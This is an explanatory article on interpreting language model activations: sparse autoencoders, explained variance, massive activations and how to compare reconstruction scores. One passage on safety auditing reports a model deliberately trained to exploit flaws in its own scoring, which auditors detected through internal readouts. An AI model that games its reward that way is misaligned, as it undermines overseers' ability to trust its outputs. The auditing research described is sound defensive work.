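# How Much of a Language Model's Internal Activity a Few Interpretable Concepts Explain

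## Activations, features and the idea of a sparse explanation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It does this with arithmetic on long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside such networks and try to work out what the numbers represent. A common approach treats each list as a mixture of a few concepts in different amounts, out of the many thousands that the model can represent. If this is right, a researcher can split a list into a few named concepts, add them back together, and get close to the original. Published estimates of how close range from under 10% to over 99%, largely because the studies measure different things.

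### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage, the vector for the last token, "is", encodes little more than the token's identity.

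Every layer then reads the list and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the vector in the stream at one layer and one position.

A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. A head copies information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, which is how anything about "France" reaches the position of "is". A model with no layers could only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

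The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In its standard form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, then multiplies by a second matrix (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The numbers between the two multiplications, after the nonlinear function, are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

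After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model predicts well, "Paris" gets one of the highest scores.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons in later layers that have to read from it. Whatever one layer writes to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. The middle of the stream is therefore the obvious place to look for what a model has computed so far, but it is hard to interpret because so much information shares so few dimensions.

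### Why a direction can stand for a concept

Just as a list of three numbers specifies a point in a room, a list of several thousand specifies a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the geometry works the same way, and directions still make sense. The best-known evidence that directions carry meaning predates transformers. Mikolov and colleagues found that if you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you land near "queen", as though the step from "man" to "woman" meant the same thing wherever you started.

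Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the general form. Each feature has a direction W and a strength x, and the activation is the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. The hypothesis only concerns how the strengths combine into the vector, so the strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, such as on whether a passage is sarcastic. One vector can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Matterhorn, using separate directions for tallness, symmetry and "peak".

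One practical reason to expect features to be stored along directions is that a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up such a feature in one step. Most other storage formats would require extra layers to decode. This reasoning gives no special role to the individual coordinates of the stream. If we rotated the whole stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically but have completely different coordinates, so there is no particular reason for an individual coordinate to mean anything. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes those axes special.

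The case for concepts as directions has to rest on experiments. It doesn't follow from the stream's design, because although layers only add to the stream, what each layer adds depends on the stream in a nonlinear way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that support for one may not support another. For example, researchers add some vectors to an activation to change the model's behaviour and use others to detect a property. Both are lists of the same length, but mathematically they are different kinds of object. Some features also need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week and the months, which models arrange in circles.

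### Superposition, and the trouble with neurons

Neurons would be the most convenient units to study because they are already part of the model. For years the obstacle was that many neurons respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) offered an explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features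 in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing toward the corners of a pentagon.

When feature directions overlap, one active feature makes its neighbours appear faintly active too, which is called interference. Interference can stay low if features are rarely active, because they are then seldom active at the same time. It also helps that real activations have far more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n.

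Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turned this into bounds. Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active at once. If any method can be used to read the features back, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If the method must be a weighted sum, which a neuron can compute, the requirement rises to roughly k² log m, and they prove that one cannot do much better. In both cases, the number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the number of possible features.

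These results show that superposition is possible, but not that large models rely on it. The 2022 paper called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, now argues against the idea. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread that circuit. A car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. Recent studies also find neurons easier to interpret than is often assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at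 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Superposition is still a hypothesis, though many methods for decomposing activations start from it.

### Rebuilding a vector from a dictionary

If directions can outnumber dimensions, breaking an activation into directions requires a list of candidates, called a dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare it to an ordinary dictionary, which holds an enormous vocabulary even though describing any one situation takes only a few words. An explanation is sparse if it uses only a few of the available directions for any one activation. Researchers get dictionaries in various ways, such as training a small network (a sparse autoencoder) to find one or deriving a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary.

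The word "feature" has several meanings. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans would recognise, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They worried that the second would exclude properties nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might use, and they tentatively preferred the third. In practice, a feature is any direction that a method treats as one unit, whether or not anyone can name it. A named concept is a feature whose meaning someone has stated in words and checked against examples.

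A small calculation shows how an activation is rebuilt from a dictionary of directions. Peng and colleagues use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which concerns tennis, a decisive victory and an event in England, among other things. In this invented example, the model has only three dimensions, its activation for the headline is (3.2, 2.2, 0.9), and the dictionary has five directions, each of length one.

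| Direction | Coordinates | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Victory | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| England | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Question | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cooking | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (3.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The sum misses by 0.1 in the last coordinate. To score it, compare squared lengths. The activation's is 3.2² + 2.2² + 0.9² = 15.89 and the leftover's is 0.01, so the three directions account for 99.9% of the squared length. (Explained variance, the usual measure, works much the same way but counts from the average activation instead of from zero.)

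Interference appears when we try to read a feature's strength directly. Projecting the activation onto the tennis direction gives 3.2, although the true strength is 2, because the victory direction points partly the same way. A different reading vector, (1, −0.75, 0.56), cancels the overlap with victory and England and gives about 2.1, but it would also respond to cooking. In a crowded space, any reading direction responds to at least one other feature. Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the direction used to read it.

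A worse problem with the example is that a mixture of 3.2 parts tennis, 2.2 parts question and 0.9 parts cooking rebuilds the activation perfectly, although the headline has nothing to do with cooking. If negative strengths are allowed, three independent directions can reach any point in three dimensions, so a good fit there proves very little. A few dozen directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can reach only a tiny fraction of the points, so a good fit is more informative. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this. If a varied enough set of activations comes from a sparse and well-behaved dictionary, then any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions. The theorem doesn't establish whether language models have such a dictionary.

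### Three questions about the same vector

Suppose the researcher can name the tennis and victory directions but doesn't know what the England direction stands for. The dictionary still rebuilds 99.9% of the squared length. Two of the three active features, or 67%, have names. The named part, (3.2, 1.6, 0), accounts for 93% of the squared length. All three percentages are correct, and a researcher could report any of them in an abstract as the share of the activation that is "interpretable".

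A direction's share of the vector is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes only the third coordinate as input. That input is 0.9, and 0.8 of it comes from England, the smallest of the three contributions to the vector. Removing England would cut the input to 0.1, while removing tennis wouldn't change it.

It is useful to ask separately how well a sparse set of features reconstructs an activation, how much of that set people can name, and whether the model uses the named features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested these separately on two small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained their feature dictionaries to keep the squared reconstruction error low. To test naming, they had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, then predict from the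 description alone how strongly the feature would respond to other texts. To test use, they gave the model under study a prompt such as "Alice gave a snack to", replaced some feature values with those from a version naming a different person, and measured how close the model's prediction came to its prediction for that version.

Their naming scores, which are correlations between predicted and actual strengths, show that a name can describe a feature poorly. A feature described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which means the predicted strengths tended to be slightly higher where the actual strengths were lower. Better descriptions might raise some of these scores. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) asks whether everything a model represents can be adequately translated into human concepts.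 If some of it can't, better descriptions won't bring the named share to 100%.

A convincing name for a feature doesn't show that the model uses it either. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Conversely, a component that accounts for little of the variance can still strongly affect the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers split Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors for various concepts into two parts: one built from 16 directions, each belonging to a single vocabulary token, and the remainder. The first part held a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item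 in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another one internally. Swapping only the first part put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

The practical interest in this comes largely from safety auditing, where people search a model's internal states for things its output doesn't reveal. The same work on Claude found the words "reward" and "bias" among the internal readouts of a model that its makers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Such findings are useful however much of the activation the concepts explain. A result that shows only harmless concepts is harder to interpret, because the auditor still has to know how much of the activation those concepts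 leave out and whether the rest affects the model's behaviour.

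## Measuring explained variance, and the few values that can dominate it

Unlike the score in the Djokovic example, explained variance counts from the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its rebuilt version, and μ is the average activation over a sample of text. The notation ‖·‖² means squared length, and both sums run over every token in the sample. The term after the minus sign is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so an FVU of 0.04 is an explained variance of 96%.

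A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Guessing the average for every token scores 0%, and anything worse than that guess gets a negative score.

Suppose activations have 100 coordinates that vary independently. The first has a variance of 900 and the other 99 have a variance of 1 each, so the total is 999. A method that rebuilds only the first coordinate explains 900/999, or 90.1%, of the variance. Rebuilding the other 99 perfectly but missing the first explains 9.9%, no matter how much the model relies on those 99.

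### Principal components

In real activations, the direction of greatest variation rarely lies along a single coordinate. Principal component analysis finds this direction, which is called the first principal component, or PC1. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions.

To compute the principal components, researchers subtract the average activation and build the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the components, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it. These variances add up to the total, so each component accounts for a share of it. In the example above, PC1 is the first coordinate, and its share is 90.1%. Principal components are computed only from the statistics of the sample, so they need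 not correspond to any concept.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured PC1's share throughout Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers numbered from 0. They also ran the same text through three untrained copies of the model, which have random weights.

| Where in the model | PC1's share of variance, trained | PC1's share, untrained copies |
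|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 4.1–4.4% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

At layer 3, the second component holds only 0.8%. The untrained copies show nothing similar, so the dominant direction must come from training.

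Explained variance can be dominated by what researchers call massive activations, which are values far larger than any others that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first one in the text. Early MLP layers produce them, and earlier research connects them to attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to heavily regardless of what the text is about. Tokens with unusually long vectors made up only 1.4% of the sample in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. But variance uses squared distances, so a token 100 times as far from the average as an ordinary one counts as much as 10,000 ordinary ones.

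The final normalisation, just before the unembedding, rescales each token's vector to a standard size. This removes most of the difference between massive and ordinary tokens, so PC1's share drops to 6.0% there.

The first principal component (PC1) appears to hold very little information about a text's content. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topic from GPT-2's activations. Average accuracy was 80.0% both with the full activations and with PC1 removed. With PC1 alone it was 38.2%, although PC1 accounts for about 97% of the variance.

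The model's predictions still depend on PC1. Replacing the PC1 value with its average in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token, while doing the same to random directions barely changed it. In GPT-2, the replacement raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73, but using the average for the token's position in the text instead of the overall average removed almost all of the increase. This suggests that the useful information in GPT-2's PC1 is mostly the token's position.

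### A high score with a third of the rest missing

Delisle and Tan mainly study how this affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which adds up the feature directions, weighted by those strengths. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions. For each token, the SAE kept only the 64 strongest features, a design known as TopK. They trained each SAE several times from different random starting points, called seeds.

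To see what the usual score hides, they split it. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU(total) = w × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all of the reported error comes from the other components. The error on those components is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error, where w is PC1's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89% and the multiplier is about 890, so a reported error of 0.037% corresponds to an error of 33.0% on the other components.

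| Model | PC1's share | Explained, total | Explained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78% |

The total score can rank models in the wrong order. Qwen's SAEs have the best total in the table but the worst score outside PC1. Gemma-2-9B's SAEs have the lowest total, yet they score better outside PC1 than Qwen's or Llama's.

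Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", though the name is slightly inaccurate because it also includes things like how common the token is. The SAEs did learn something real about this variance, leaving 14% of it unexplained on GPT-2, compared with 36% for a method that used the 64 most useful principal components for each token.

### Why the most important features change between runs

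Researchers often rank features by ablation: they set one feature to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In GPT-2, the top-ranked features were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. Of the top 50, 47 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of a random 50. (Two features count as counterparts if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7.) Three of the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, showed the opposite, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurring.

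This happens because an SAE can build one big vector in many ways. Suppose PC1 points along the first axis and the SAE has to rebuild (6, 0). A single feature pointing along (1, 0) can do this with strength 6. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5, can also do it, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but doesn't penalize their strengths, so it doesn't favour the first solution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the sideways parts can point almost anywhere, and each training run ends with a different arrangement.

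This also explains why such features look so important. Deleting one of the pair leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4), so the model receives a sideways component of 4 that was not in the original activation. Deleting both would remove that component. Delisle and Tan tested this by deleting only the sideways component of each top-50 feature, which left the rebuilt PC1 intact. In four of the most affected models, this alone caused 88–100% of the damage that deleting the whole feature did.

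Each model had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned features, called tiles. They made up about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. The problem is therefore concentrated at the very top of the ranking, where researchers look when they pick features to study.

### Remedies

The main remedy, used by Delisle and Tan, is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back afterwards so that the language model still receives it. With this "bypass", the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

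Bypass also improved the reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features for directions related to PC1, leaving about one for the rest of the vector. In Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass cut the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 33.0% to 21.8%, and it reduced the harm from running the model on rebuilt activations by 44%. Elsewhere, the error outside PC1 fell by only 1–5% of its previous value.

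The top features also became easier to describe in several models. In a description test much like that of Cunningham and colleagues, the score for Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.73. But the descriptions got worse for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Two easier remedies fix the ranking. For an existing SAE, researchers can leave out any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur. When training a new SAE, they can add a penalty on the total strength of the active features. In the example above, the penalty is 6 for the single feature and 10 for the pair, so it favours the single feature. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%.

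Even with these remedies, the usual score, total explained variance, is uninformative. Qwen's bypass SAEs explain 99.98% of the total variance but only 78% of the variance outside PC1, which has to be calculated separately. The remedies also don't make SAEs reproducible in general. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features recur, with or without bypass.

### What to check before comparing two percentages

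Some scores measure variation from zero instead of from the average, so the baseline is the first thing to check. If the first of the 100 coordinates averages 60, a method that outputs the average vector for every token scores 78% measured from zero and 0% measured from the average.

The order of averaging also matters. The formula at the start of this section adds up the errors over all tokens and divides once. *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, reports that two software packages for evaluating SAEs instead computed a fraction for each token and then averaged the fractions. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 1,000 from the average and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 10 and a squared error of 5. Dividing once gives an FVU of 15/1,010, or 1.5%. Averaging the two tokens' fractions, 1% and 50%, gives 25.5%. The two versions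 were roughly proportional for the SAEs that stefanhex compared, but the ratio varied between layers.

The choice of tokens can matter even more. Delisle and Tan scored a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token passages and 88.1% on 2,049-token ones, where PC1 held much less of the total. But it explained slightly more of the variance outside PC1 on the long passages (82%) than on the short ones (81%). Leaving out the first token of each passage reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 but hardly changes it in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations also occur later in the text.

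Some researchers filter out extreme tokens instead. Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained without them. Delisle and Tan tested these SAEs with and without the extreme tokens, which made up about 0.8% of the sample. Filtering them out raised the score of one SAE at layer 7 from −2% to 76%, but lowered the score of another at layer 18 from 85% to 72%.

Normalisation changes the units in which a study measures error. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every token's activation to the same length before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, the unexplained fraction of variance outside PC1 was 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the rescaled units.

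Whitening goes further and gives all directions equal variance. If the columns of E are the principal components and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances, the whitened activation is

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

Whitening rotates the activation onto its principal components and divides each one by its standard deviation. In the 100-coordinate example, rebuilding only the first coordinate would then explain 1% instead of 90.1%. But directions with tiny variance, which may be noise, would count as much as any other.

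Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on whitened activations from two models but undid the whitening before scoring them. Average explained variance fell from 83.7% to 79.4% for TopK SAEs and from 81.3% to 77.2% for an older design. But accuracy on 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, using a single feature for each, rose from about 75% to 81% for both designs. Similarly, Delisle and Tan found that whitening more than doubled the total error in Qwen-2.5-7B but reduced the error outside PC1 from 32% to 20%. *SAEBench*, a benchmark that compares over 200 SAEs, also found that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably lead to better practical performance.

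Two scores should also be compared at a similar number of directions per token. In GPT-2, raising the number of active features per token from 32 to 128 reduced the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 from 18% to 11%.

A percentage of explained variance is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any set of directions explains some of the variance. Ten random directions in a 100-dimensional space capture 10% of the variance on average, and a method that can pick the best ten for each token from a list of thousands will capture more. Even a method that doesn't combine features can explain much of the variance. When stefanhex sorted a small model's activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, the centres explained 72–87% of the variance.

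Only some studies subtract a baseline. The vocabulary directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explain. The 99.96% for Qwen-2.5-7B includes whatever random directions would have captured, and the first principal component (PC1) accounts for nearly all of it. The two figures also come from different models and different dictionaries, so the gap between them doesn't show that Qwen's activations are easier to interpret.

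## Rebuilding activations from learned features

Most of the scores in the previous section are for SAEs, the most common way to get a dictionary. Researchers don't choose an SAE's concepts in advance. Training starts with random directions and adjusts them over millions of activations until a few at a time are enough to rebuild each activation. Researchers then try to work out what the directions mean.

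### From activation to feature strengths and back

For an activation x, an SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc measures one feature, and b_enc adds a constant to each measurement. The sparsity rule σ then sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative, which gives f, the list of feature strengths. The second line is the decoder. The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums them, and adds b_dec, a vector that is the same for every token.

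The Djokovic headline from earlier has the activation (3.2, 2.2, 0.9). Suppose the encoder reads tennis with (1, −0.75, 0.5625), victory with (0, 1.25, −0.9375) and England with (0, 0, 1.25). This gives strengths of 2.06, 1.91 and 1.13. Suppose it reads question with (0, 1, 0) and cooking with (0, 0, 1), which gives 2.2 and 0.9. Adding constants of −2.5 and −1 makes both negative, so σ sets them to zero. The decoder multiplies the other three features' directions by their strengths and adds the results, which gives (3.2, 2.2, 0.9) up to rounding. The strengths differ slightly from the true values of 2, 2 and 1 because the SAE also uses these features to rebuild the stray 0.1 that belonged to none of them.

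To train an SAE, researchers run a language model over a lot of text, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the matrices and constants to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the SAE for using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers also keep every dictionary direction at length one. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the SAE could avoid a penalty on feature strengths by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

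Their 2023 SAE used the same vectors for reading and writing. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent set of SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In these SAEs, the reading vectors start out equal to the dictionary directions but can become different during training. This lets them cancel interference between overlapping features, as the tennis vector does in the example.

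### Keeping most features at zero

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. The original method was an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all feature strengths, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss. If the dictionary directions are at right angles, a feature with true strength a and learned strength f contributes (a − f)² + λf to the loss. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak features, as intended, but it also makes the strong ones too low by λ/2, an error known as shrinkage.

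TopK SAEs, like those of Delisle and Tan, don't need the penalty, so the strengths of the features they keep don't shrink. The researcher also sets exactly how many features are active for each token. The drawback is that a comma gets as many features as a difficult technical term.

JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged and lower values become zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Training penalizes the number of active features, called L0, regardless of their strengths. This makes training harder because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the same features active, so the slope needed to adjust the threshold is zero. Researchers substitute an approximate slope near the threshold, which adds another setting to tune.

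Suppose an encoder outputs 2.1, 1.9, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for five features on one token and 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on another.

| Rule | Strengths on first token | Strengths on second token |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1.85, 1.65, 0.85, 0.05, 0 | 1.25, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.1, 1.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.5 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.1, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

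TopK and JumpReLU both use an average of two features per token in this example, but TopK drops a strong feature from the first token and keeps a weak one on the second. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of tokens. If it kept four readings across these two tokens, it would choose the same features as JumpReLU. However, whether BatchTopK counts a feature as active depends on what else is in the batch.

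McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it gives slightly better reconstructions at the same sparsity. They also penalised features that were active too often, which removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss instead of the sparsity rule. For example, the loss might add up the errors of three reconstructions: one from the first 1,000 features, one from the first 4,000 and one from all 16,000. This pushes the earliest features to stay general, because they also have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. *SAEBench* found that these SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than others but are better at keeping different concepts in different features. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Gemma 3 SAEs use a version of this loss.

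In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) instead set the number of features, k, by the complexity of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages for complexity from 0 to 10, then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, to predict the rating from the activation at the passage's last token. An S-shaped function turns the prediction into a k between 20 and 320, so a passage in the middle of the scale gets 170 features. With 16,384 features in the dictionary, AdaptiveK had a lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at the same average sparsity. But it needs the ratings, the probe and three stages of training. The probe also predicts the ratings only roughly, with a correlation of 0.72 on Pythia-70M.

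### Active features, dictionary size and explained variance

Allowing more active features should improve the reconstruction, since an SAE can always leave the extra ones at zero. But a list of several thousand features wouldn't explain much. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot the reconstruction error against L0.

A larger dictionary improves reconstruction at every L0, because the best 50 directions out of 262,144 will usually fit an activation better than the best 50 out of 16,384. For the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 or enlarging the dictionary improved reconstruction and had little effect on how well labels described the features. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 features and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most purposes.

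Listing the active features takes more information when the dictionary is larger, even if L0, the number of active features, stays the same. Identifying one feature takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 18 bits in a dictionary of 262,144, so a list of 50 takes about 200 more bits with the larger dictionary.

Explained variance can also be a poor guide to choosing L0. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 of 80 or 160. Doubling L0 hardly changed the explained variance averaged over the layers, but the model's predictions from the rebuilt activations were generally better at the higher L0. Massive activations may be why explained variance hardly changed, since they can hide improvements in the rest of the vector.

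The larger dictionary wasn't always better. On attention layer outputs, SAEs with 65,000 features restored the model's performance less consistently than those with 16,000 at the same L0. At layer 2, their explained variance was unusually low.

The table below compares published figures for the residual stream. The 2026 rows are from Delisle and Tan's experiments. The 2024 rows are from *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, in which Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on all of a model's layers.

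| Model | Year | Layer | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2026 | Middle | 3,072 | 64 | 99.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2026 | Middle | 9,216 | 64 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 2024 | All | 49,152 | 32 | 89.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2024 | All | 131,072 | 32 | 89.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2024 | All | 147,456 | 32 | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2024 | All | 196,608 | 32 | 70.1% |

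For the two models that appear twice, the 2024 dictionary is 16 times as large, but the score is at least 9 points lower. The 2024 SAEs had half as many active features and had to reconstruct activations from every layer. Lawson and colleagues also standardised the activations first, which probably reduced the influence of massive activations. The figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the lower scores.

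The 2024 results also give a reason not to rank models by this score. The SAE for Llama-3.2-3B explained less variance than the one for Gemma-2-2B, yet running each model on its rebuilt activations raised prediction loss by 0.35 for Llama and 1.48 for Gemma.

### Whether features split or persist

A larger dictionary can rebuild activations more accurately than a smaller one without keeping the smaller one's features. In feature splitting, one broad feature becomes several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a narrower feature activates instead.

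Rewarding sparsity can lead to both. Suppose a model stores "pet" and "dog" along two directions at right angles, and "dog" is active only when "pet" is, each at strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two active features to represent a dog, with a total strength of 2. If its dog feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it needs only that feature, at strength 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good. A penalty on either the number of active features or their total strength is lower for this second solution, in which the pet feature no longer fires for dogs.

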